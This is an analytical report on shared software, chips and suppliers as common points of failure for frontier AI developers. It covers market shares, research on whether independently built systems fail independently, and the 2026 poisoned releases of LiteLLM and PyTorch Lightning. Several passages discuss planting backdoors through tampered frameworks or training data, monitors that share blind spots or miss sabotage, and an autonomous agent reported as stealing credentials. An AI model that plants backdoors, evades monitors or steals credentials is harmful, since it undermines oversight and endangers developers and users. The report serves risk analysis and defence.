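# Shared training software and chips as a common point of failure for frontier AI

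## The software and chips that frontier AI models share

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the leading Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Rival companies build these models, but none of them builds everything itself. Each model runs on a stack, the layers of software and hardware from the training code down to the chip, and several rivals often use the same product at a given layer. A fault in that product can then affect every company that uses it.

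A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a component or flaw. For example, a homeowner might buy a spare cellar pump in case the main one breaks down, but plug both into the same circuit. A storm that floods the cellar and cuts the power would then stop both pumps when they are needed.

Software has produced much larger cases. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. *Concentrated Compute as a Cybersecurity Risk*, a Longterm Wiki reference page on AI risk, says a comparable failure in Nvidia's software could corrupt training at several AI companies at once. The comparison is only partly right, because CrowdStrike's update installed itself everywhere within hours, while an AI developer decides when to install a new driver or library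 and has good reason to keep versions fixed during a long training run. A shared flaw can therefore leave many developers exposed for months without causing them all to fail on the same day.

### One training step, from the code to the factory

In each training step, a language model reads a batch of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. The training code measures how wrong the predictions were, calculates how much each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. A frontier training run repeats this many thousands of times.

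The top layer is the developer's own model code, which specifies the model's structure and the order of operations. Companies share this layer least, although makers of open models freely reuse one another's designs.

The next layer down is the framework, the library in which developers write the model and its training. It supplies the basic operations and, most importantly, calculates gradients automatically. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. PyTorch, which began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, dominates outside Google. Google uses its own framework, JAX. Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle are the main Chinese alternatives.

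A frontier model is too large for one chip, so a distributed-training library has to divide the work. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which runs on top of PyTorch, can split individual matrices across chips, assign successive blocks of the model to different groups of chips, and run copies of the whole arrangement on different portions of the data, all at the same time. Many developers who publish their methods use Megatron-LM or code derived from it. Microsoft's DeepSpeed and PyTorch's own tools are common alternatives. The closed laboratories mostly keep their versions private.

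When the program reaches an operation such as a matrix multiplication, it launches a kernel, a small program that performs that operation on an accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI). Some kernels are ready-made, and a compiler generates others by translating the model code into instructions for a particular chip. PyTorch's compiler writes many of its kernels in Triton, a language that OpenAI released, while JAX uses Google's XLA compiler, which can target both Google's chips and Nvidia's. Triton, Nvidia's and AMD's compilers, and the part of XLA that targets Nvidia chips all build on LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit. LLVM is therefore common to some companies that do not share PyTorch or CUDA.

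The ready-made kernels mostly come from the chip's vendor. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, includes cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for other common neural-network operations. NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, carries data between chips. In a training step, it mainly adds up the gradients that each group of chips has computed from its own portion of the data, so that every group uses the same total to change the weights. An error in that sum would reach every copy of the model. Other vendors supply counterparts, including AMD's ROCm, Amazon's Neuron and Huawei's CANN.

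The driver, a component of the operating system, gives programs access to the accelerator and its memory. Firmware, the software inside the chip, starts up the chip and manages it. Anyone who buys an Nvidia GPU effectively has to use Nvidia's driver and firmware, so Nvidia's share at these two layers follows its share of chips.

Most leading AI chips depend on the same few manufacturers, even when different companies design them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the chips with data, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate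 manufacturing chain because American export controls cut the company off from TSMC. Most problems in chip manufacturing would not disrupt running models the way a software bug can. If TSMC's factories stopped, the designers that rely on it would run short of new chips, but models already in use would keep running. However, a manufacturing defect that made finished chips calculate wrongly could affect models already in use.

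Serving a finished model uses much the same stack from the framework down, plus an inference server on top, such as vLLM or SGLang, that receives users' requests and returns answers.

Each layer also depends on dozens of side libraries, so the stack is more complicated than a single column. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined three frameworks and counted 97 Python modules that TensorFlow depended on, 137 libraries under Caffe and 48 modules under Torch, PyTorch's predecessor. They listed 15 flaws with entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Eleven were in OpenCV, an image-processing library that both Caffe and Torch could use to read pictures. A developer who had switched from Caffe to that version of Torch for safety would have kept all eleven. Caffe and Torch have since fallen out of use, but two frameworks that look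 like independent choices can still read their input through the same code.

### How far frontier models depend on PyTorch, CUDA and Nvidia

There is little evidence for Longterm Wiki's figures on how much advanced AI depends on the same products, and better data contradict the hardware figures. Longterm Wiki puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at 90 to 95 percent, CUDA's share of AI training at about 95 percent, and PyTorch's share at about 80 percent of research and 60 percent of production use. These figures are a strong form of the common claim that practically all advanced AI relies on the same combination of products.

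Chips differ greatly in power, so a fair comparison needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, uses the H100-equivalent. To calculate it, the database divides a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database's figures are estimates, with uncertainty ranges that mostly span a factor of about two, and a chip's real performance can differ from its specification.

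Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had a little over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, and about half of the chips by number. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026. A market share above 90 percent probably reflects only chips sold on the open market, which excludes the TPUs that Google keeps for its own data centres.

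Google's TPUs provide the most AI computing power after Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned TPUs equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s, while Nvidia had sold chips equivalent to more than 13 million. On these figures, Google has a little under a fifth of the world total, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei together have roughly 15 percent. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would make up about a third of that 15 percent. Huawei supplied roughly 6 percent of chips in 2025, but probably a smaller share of the computing power, since its chips are slower than Nvidia's current ones.

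These shares are changing. Epoch AI's Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their total computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than half that of all the TPUs Google had owned nine months earlier.

World totals include much computing unrelated to frontier models, such as ranking advertisements. The chips used by the frontier laboratories look less uniform. OpenAI predominantly uses Nvidia chips. Meta's fleet is about 80 percent Nvidia and 20 percent AMD, excluding its own low-volume chips. Amazon's Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by electrical power (Epoch AI's range is 35 to 70 percent), and TPUs and Nvidia GPUs made up the rest. TPUs provide about three-quarters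 of Google's own computing power. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory add up to about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia chips would make up between 45 and 65 percent. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Anthropic's remaining capacity is split between TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, or how many of Google's Nvidia chips DeepMind uses. Including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, whose data centres run on Nvidia GPUs, would raise Nvidia's share.

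Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing may have shrunk since. *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts it at only 10 percent and reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang called Anthropic an exception, not a trend. Two events in October 2026 cast doubt on that claim. Michael Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that, within two days, OpenAI announced plans to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them.

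CUDA's share of AI training depends on Nvidia's, because developers ordinarily use CUDA to program only Nvidia GPUs. CUDA therefore cannot account for 95 percent of AI training when Google trains Gemini on TPUs and Anthropic runs a large part of its work on Trainium.

PyTorch use is harder to count, because developers have even less reason to disclose their framework than their chips, and many disclose neither. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation, papers and code of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. For at least 40 percent, they found no sign of the hardware used in training. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or at least about two-thirds of those with any sign of hardware. That share may be somewhat high,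 because the search treated a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, and PyTorch keeps the word "cuda" in its commands even when it runs on AMD chips.

The table below shows what is public about leading models. For open models, the framework listed is often the one used in the developer's released code for running the model. That code is good but not conclusive evidence of what the private training code uses.

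| Model (developer) | Chips | Framework | Source for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Mainly TPUs | JAX | Ríos and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia; no public split by model | No public record by model | Ríos and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Predominantly Nvidia | PyTorch, the company's declared standard since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,000 Nvidia H100s | PyTorch | Epoch AI |
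| Grok (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | Nvidia | JAX for Grok-1 in 2023; later models unclear | Longterm Wiki |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | Trainium and Nvidia | No public record | Ríos and colleagues |
| Mistral's models | Nvidia, according to reports | PyTorch in released code | Ríos and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nvidia only | In-house training system; PyTorch in released code | Ríos and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 | Nvidia and Huawei for training, Huawei for serving, according to reports | In-house training system | Ríos and colleagues |
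| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nvidia and Alibaba's own T-Head chips, according to reports | PyTorch in released code | Ríos and colleagues |
| GLM (Zhipu AI) | Huawei Ascend for at least one model | MindSpore for GLM-Image | Ríos and colleagues |

The premise is roughly right for OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and the older DeepSeek models. It is at best half right for Claude and wrong for Gemini, the only leading family that doesn't use PyTorch and mostly doesn't use Nvidia chips. The table also suggests that PyTorch is more widely used than CUDA. Ríos and colleagues recognised each vendor's chips by software names, including torch-neuronx for Amazon and torch-mlu and torch-musa for the Chinese designers Cambricon and Moore Threads. All three are add-ons that let PyTorch code run on chips other than Nvidia's, so a developer can change chips, drivers and vendor libraries but keep PyTorch and any flaws in it.

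### Four outcomes of a shared fault

How much a shared fault matters depends on whether it causes an outage, allows the theft of data or weights, lowers quality without anyone noticing, or lets someone tamper with what a model learns.

An outage is the easiest kind of failure to notice. When a training run halts or a service stops responding, engineers find out within minutes, fix the cause and restart from a saved copy of the weights. Most of the flaws that Xiao and colleagues found made a program crash, hang or use up its memory. The harm can be serious, and an outage across several providers could endanger lives if hospitals or power companies relied on them without a fallback. But the damage largely stops when the service returns, and nobody has gained a dangerous capability in the meantime.

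Theft of a model's weights leaves the service running and may go unnoticed. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the thief can train away its refusals and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, which could contribute to a catastrophe. Shared software and chips add relatively little to this risk if the leading models are close in ability, because weights from one company already give an attacker most of what weights from five would. The main danger of a common flaw is then that it lets the attacker pick the worst-defended company.

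In a silent loss of quality, the system returns wrong or worse results without raising an error. Ríos and colleagues cite a test in which the same model, GLM-4.6, scored anywhere from about 0 to 85 percent on a set of difficult science questions, depending on which company was serving it. Anyone would notice a score near zero, but a loss of a few points could persist for months. Because these errors are accidental, they are far more likely to make a model generally worse than to give it a coherent harmful purpose. A small loss of accuracy is more worrying in a model that checks other models for dangerous behaviour, because more of that behaviour then goes undetected.

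An attacker who controls a framework, a compiler or a training machine could tamper with the data or the weights so that the model learns a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Sharing matters most for this outcome, because the same attacker could plant the same trigger in models from several companies. A company that uses one model to supervise another might then find that both respond to it. Tampering is also the hardest of the four outcomes to bring about, because the change has to work inside private training code that the attacker may never have seen and survive all later training.

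The same flaw can lead to more than one of these outcomes, depending on who finds it. Xiao and colleagues describe a bug in OpenCV's reader for BMP images, which used a number from the file without checking it and could write past the end of a buffer. An accidentally damaged image might only crash the program. The researchers built an image that gave them remote control of the machine, and an attacker with that control could then steal a model or tamper with it.

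## Whether separately built systems fail independently

Using different frameworks or chips protects AI developers from a common-mode failure only if the products fail on different occasions. People often assume that they will. If each of two systems fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Aircraft and railway engineers hoped for similar gains from software written by separate teams, and in the 1980s researchers began to check whether this approach was delivering them.

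### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. This guards against design mistakes, which a spare copy of a single program would repeat. Its advocates assumed that separately written versions would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

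Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, work out 241 yes-or-no results, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

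Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected by chance.

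Students who had never met made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Rounding is a worse problem in AI software, which does much of its arithmetic in 16 or even 8 bits. More than one student overlooked a possible arrangement of the points when testing whether three points lie on a line. Some of the students' programs also failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes in unrelated parts of the code.

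The main objections came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They said the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming a casual classroom exercise. In their own experiment with flight-control software, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

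Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a test of whether failures were independent, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, a lower rate than any the critics had published. A program written at Irvine by someone with more than ten years of professional experience still tended to fail on the same inputs as one written by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

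The best answer to the critics is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of them. The group tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent. The objection about size is still partly valid. The Virginia and Irvine programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, while an AI stack has millions, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs. Their result shows that independence can't be assumed, but it can't be used to estimate how strongly failures in PyTorch and JAX are related.

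Voting among different versions still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, though by a much smaller factor than if the versions had failed independently. The average group of three failed on about 40 inputs in a million, against 700 for a single version. Independent failures would have brought that down to about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

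### How hard inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such a result was likely. Of all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, some share θ(x) will fail on a given input x. This share is the input's difficulty.

Now pick two of the programs at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Since the teams worked separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance that both fail, average θ(x)² over all the inputs that the system will meet. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

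P(both fail) = (mean failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average probability that one fails. The actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a program fails on it. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so the two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never communicate.

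Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, that two separately built versions of a system each have a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each version then has a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the versions failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.005², or 0.000025. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, where they fail together a quarter of the time, so the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. That is a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the variance in the chance of failure between inputs.

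An attacker makes this worse by choosing inputs deliberately. One who worked out which inputs were hard and sent only those would defeat both versions a quarter of the time.

The result is less pessimistic if the teams work in different ways. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives each development method its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. In the example above, if the two methods had trouble with sets of inputs that did not overlap, the two versions would never fail together.

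Chips from different designers come closer to failing independently than two student programs do, because their compilers, number formats and memory layouts all differ. But they do the same mathematics, so a model that produces extremely large or small numbers could cause trouble on both. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming that the parts of a real system fail together less often than independent parts would, and concluded that its builders have to measure how often this happens.

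It is hard to test whether separately built systems fail independently when failures are rare. Showing with 99 percent confidence that even one system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. A company could run that many small test calculations on two kinds of chip, but it could never observe that many frontier training runs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

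Coding models have made separate versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method as a result. But Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that two studies from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and found that the agents' programs often failed together. Ghanem also cites a finding that the errors of different language models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If two AI developers have the same model write their kernels, their stacks could contain the same mistake even if they shared no libraries.

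### Shared parts and the beta factor

Eckhardt and Lee's model is about mistakes in software that people write separately. Two systems can also depend on one actual component, such as a driver or a power supply. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which may still be the most common way to allow for this. Beta (β) is the fraction of a system's failures that come from a shared cause and so take down every system at once. The remaining failures are independent. For two systems that each fail with probability p:

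P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

If each of two systems has a failure probability of p = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from a shared part, the chance that both fail independently is 0.009², or 0.000081, and the chance of a shared failure is 0.001. The total chance that both fail is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 that full independence would give, even though only one in ten of each system's failures involves the shared part.

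Adding a third system of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause would disable it too. The chance that all three fail is still about 0.001. Cutting β to 0.01 would reduce the chance that two systems both fail to about 0.0002. For a developer that already has one backup, looking for what the backup shares with the main system is therefore usually better than buying another.

The right β is hard to find. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for industrial control systems, engineers estimate it by answering 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training. This gives a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for the computers that make the decisions, and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. The scores are also meant for equipment that engineers have deliberately kept apart. Two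 AI developers who both run PyTorch on Nvidia chips haven't tried to keep their stacks apart, so a β from this range would probably be much too low for them.

### When one sound system is enough, and when one failure is enough

Making joint failure less likely is not always the right aim, because it can raise the chance that at least one developer fails. Suppose each of two developers' stacks has a 0.05 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the stacks fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. If the developers share one stack with the same 0.05 chance of failure, either both fail or neither does, so both of these chances are 0.05.

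| Two developers' stacks | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Separate, but with β = 0.1 | about 0.007 | about 0.093 |
| One shared stack | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Diversity makes years with two failures rarer and years with one failure more common, but the expected number of failures is 0.1 in every row. This helps when only one system needs to work, but hurts when a single failure is enough to do the damage.

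In monitoring, one sound system is enough. Suppose a company has two monitors reading everything its coding agents do, and an alarm from either one stops the agent. If both monitors run on the same inference server, and a bug there cuts off the end of long inputs, both will miss any sabotage in the part they never receive. If they ran on separate servers, one would probably still catch it.

The monitors' judgement matters as much as the software they run on. Ghanem uses a version of Eckhardt and Lee's formula to make the same argument about models that write code and models that check it. Ghanem also proposes measuring the problem by dividing the rate at which the checker misses flaws in the writer's code by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above one means that the two models share blind spots.

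A company that serves the same model on two stacks has a copy of the weights on each, so a thief who can break into either one gets the whole model. Adding the second stack therefore increases the risk of theft, though it also reduces the risk of an outage because the service can keep running if the first stack goes down. For a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, that looks like a bad trade, because a theft is permanent, unlike an outage.

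A second system can expose silent errors if somebody compares the results. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two different programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. An AI developer could repeat a sample of its training steps on another kind of chip. A wrong result in that sample would then go unnoticed only if both chips produced nearly the same wrong result. Training would be interrupted more often, however, because an error on either chip would be enough to stop it.

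### The monoculture argument and the CrowdStrike outage

The best-known argument for software diversity is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), in which Geer, Pfleeger and five other security experts warned that Microsoft Windows, with 94 percent of the American consumer market, had become a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next computer was likely to run the same software. The experts argued that spare machines protect against random breakdowns but are little use against an attack that can reach all of them, because only machines with different software would survive it.

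A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases published the report. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer at the consulting company @Stake after it came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

One objection was that attackers target whatever is popular. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes the analyst Michael Gartenberg, who pointed out that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. That may be true, but it concerns how many attacks each system attracts. Geer and colleagues worried mainly about how many machines a single attack could bring down, and Geer said an all-Linux world would be just as bad.

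Schneier (2010), one of the seven, later wrote in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that monoculture was still dangerous but that the argument was too simple. Computers that run the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most about 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes money and expertise, and one system secured by experts is safer than two that nobody on the staff knows well. Schneier added that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network is vulnerable to attacks on any of its parts.

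The point about expertise applies to AI developers, because few engineers know a second chip's software as well as they know CUDA. The last two claims depend on what the systems are for. If an attacker can do the damage from any part of a network, as with stolen weights, the network is only as secure as its weakest part. If one working system is enough, adding a second independent one greatly reduces the chance of total failure, from 0.05 to 0.0025 in the table above.

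The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 supports both sides. The faulty update was a small data file for Falcon, the company's security software, which runs so deep inside Windows that its crash took the whole machine down. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand. Spare Windows computers running Falcon crashed along with the main ones, while Macs and Linux machines kept working, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted. But most Windows computers were fine, as Schneier would have predicted, because they didn't run Falcon or weren't online to receive the file. Microsoft estimated that fewer than one percent crashed. Windows's market share would therefore have been a poor measure of the risk, because the shared point of failure was Falcon.

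The outage also shows why a system should differ from its backup, not just from the other systems a service needs. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, largely because it took days to get its crew-tracking system working properly again. An airline needs crew tracking, check-in and baggage handling all at once. Running each on a different operating system would have kept some of them running that day, but flights would still have stopped if any one was down. A backup for each system, on machines without Falcon, would have kept the planes flying.

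## Poisoned releases of Lightning and LiteLLM in 2026

CrowdStrike released its faulty update by accident, but in a supply-chain attack someone deliberately distributes harmful software through a channel the victims trust. For AI developers, the most exposed channel is probably the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python programmers install packages of ready-made code.

The attacker first gains the ability to publish new versions of a popular package, usually by stealing a maintainer's password or access token (a string of characters that lets a program log in). Whoever planted the XZ Utils backdoor gained it by contributing to the project for years. The attacker then publishes a version that works like the old one but also runs hidden code.

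Many victims install a poisoned release without deciding to. Companies rebuild and test their software automatically, often many times a day, and a build that doesn't specify an exact version usually installs the newest. Installing a package also installs the other packages it needs, so a team can install one that nobody there has heard of. Build machines often hold credentials for cloud accounts, private code and package sites, which the hidden code copies and sends to the attacker. If any of these credentials belong to the maintainer of another package, the attacker can poison that package too.

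### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to any of more than 100 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts its downloads at roughly 3.4 million a day. A gateway is an attractive target because it holds its user's keys to every model service it connects to.

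The March 2026 attack began with Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security that developers use to find known flaws in their software. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from Trivy's developers in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so an intruder may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

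LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy in its automated builds. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three mistakes that let the attackers go further. The build fetched Trivy without pinning its version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which Trivy could therefore read. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token that leaked through Trivy.

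LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first malicious version, 1.82.7, to 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The attackers apparently uploaded it straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and was more dangerous because its malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, whereas the malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program used LiteLLM. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to AI services.

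Engineers discovered the malware because a bug made it start so many copies of itself that machines ran out of memory, and they traced the crashes to LiteLLM. One of them, Callum McMahon, used Claude to confirm that the code was malicious and find out whom to contact at PyPI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Snyk's early account implies three hours, but the shorter time fits better with SOCRadar's timeline and PyPI's download records.

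Those records also give the best measure of the attack's reach. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes. SOCRadar reports hundreds of thousands of automated installs, but a rate of 3.4 million downloads a day would produce only about 94,000 in 40 minutes. The number of victims could be far smaller than 47,000, since one company's build system may download the same version many times. Hnyk also found that 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version.

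The attack on LiteLLM was part of a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, the main package site for JavaScript, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, to LiteLLM, and on 27 March to a package from the telecoms company Telnyx.

### What the August analysis changed

In August 2026 new data on the stolen files made the attack look much larger. Ofonagoro (2026), among others, reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious LiteLLM releases might have exposed that many organisations. SOCRadar then examined the 2,188 records it could tie to a particular organisation and found that 2,085 of them (95 percent) showed stolen data from before 24 March, before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest record dates from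 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built their malicious version of Trivy.

The campaign was therefore longer and wider than first reported, but LiteLLM's part in it was smaller than the August headlines implied. At most 103 of the organisations in SOCRadar's records could have first lost data through LiteLLM. The true number may be higher, because the stolen files came from automated build systems and many people would have installed LiteLLM on laptops or servers.

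A match to one of the 2,500 organisations means that a stolen file probably came from its systems, but doesn't confirm a break-in. SOCRadar rates only 56 percent of the matches as high-confidence. Some of the credentials did lead to damage. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had given the thieves access to a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

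### Mercor and the developers who share it

The closest known link between the March attack and frontier developers is Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

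An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples that seemed to contain internal messages. Other reports suggested that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, but nobody had confirmed this by early April. TechInformed reports that Mercor declined to say whether Lapsus$'s claims were connected to LiteLLM, or whether anyone had taken customers' data. There is good evidence that the attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor, but not that it reached the laboratories' secrets.

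OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all given work to the same supplier, so they were at risk even if they had not installed the poisoned releases themselves. Using different chips did not protect them. Such work can reveal which skills a developer wants its next model to have and how it judges the answers. One break-in at the supplier could expose this information for all three rivals, which would help other developers catch up, including those that take less care over safety.

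An intruder who could change a supplier's data, not just copy it, could try to plant the same backdoor in several companies' models, although the companies might filter out the altered examples. Neither Nolan nor TechInformed mentions any sign that the intruders at Mercor tried this.

### PyTorch Lightning and the distance to a training run

PyTorch Lightning is more directly involved in model training than LiteLLM is. It is a separate library on top of PyTorch that supplies the training loop, so researchers don't have to write their own. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes how attackers who had taken over the publisher's account released malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on 30 April 2026. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded Lightning. It stole credentials for cloud services and for GitHub, the main site for sharing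 code, and tried to use them to publish infected versions of the victim's own projects.

Someone flagged Lightning 2.6.2 as suspicious within minutes, and 2.6.3 came out 13 minutes after 2.6.2. Users might have thought the newer version was a fix, but it contained the same malware with small changes, apparently to get past scanners. The project's advisory, *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) in the OSV vulnerability database, still listed the cause as under investigation on 12 May. Neither the advisory nor Sonatype gives any indication of how long the versions were online or how many people downloaded them, so this attack's reach is much harder to judge than that of the LiteLLM attack.

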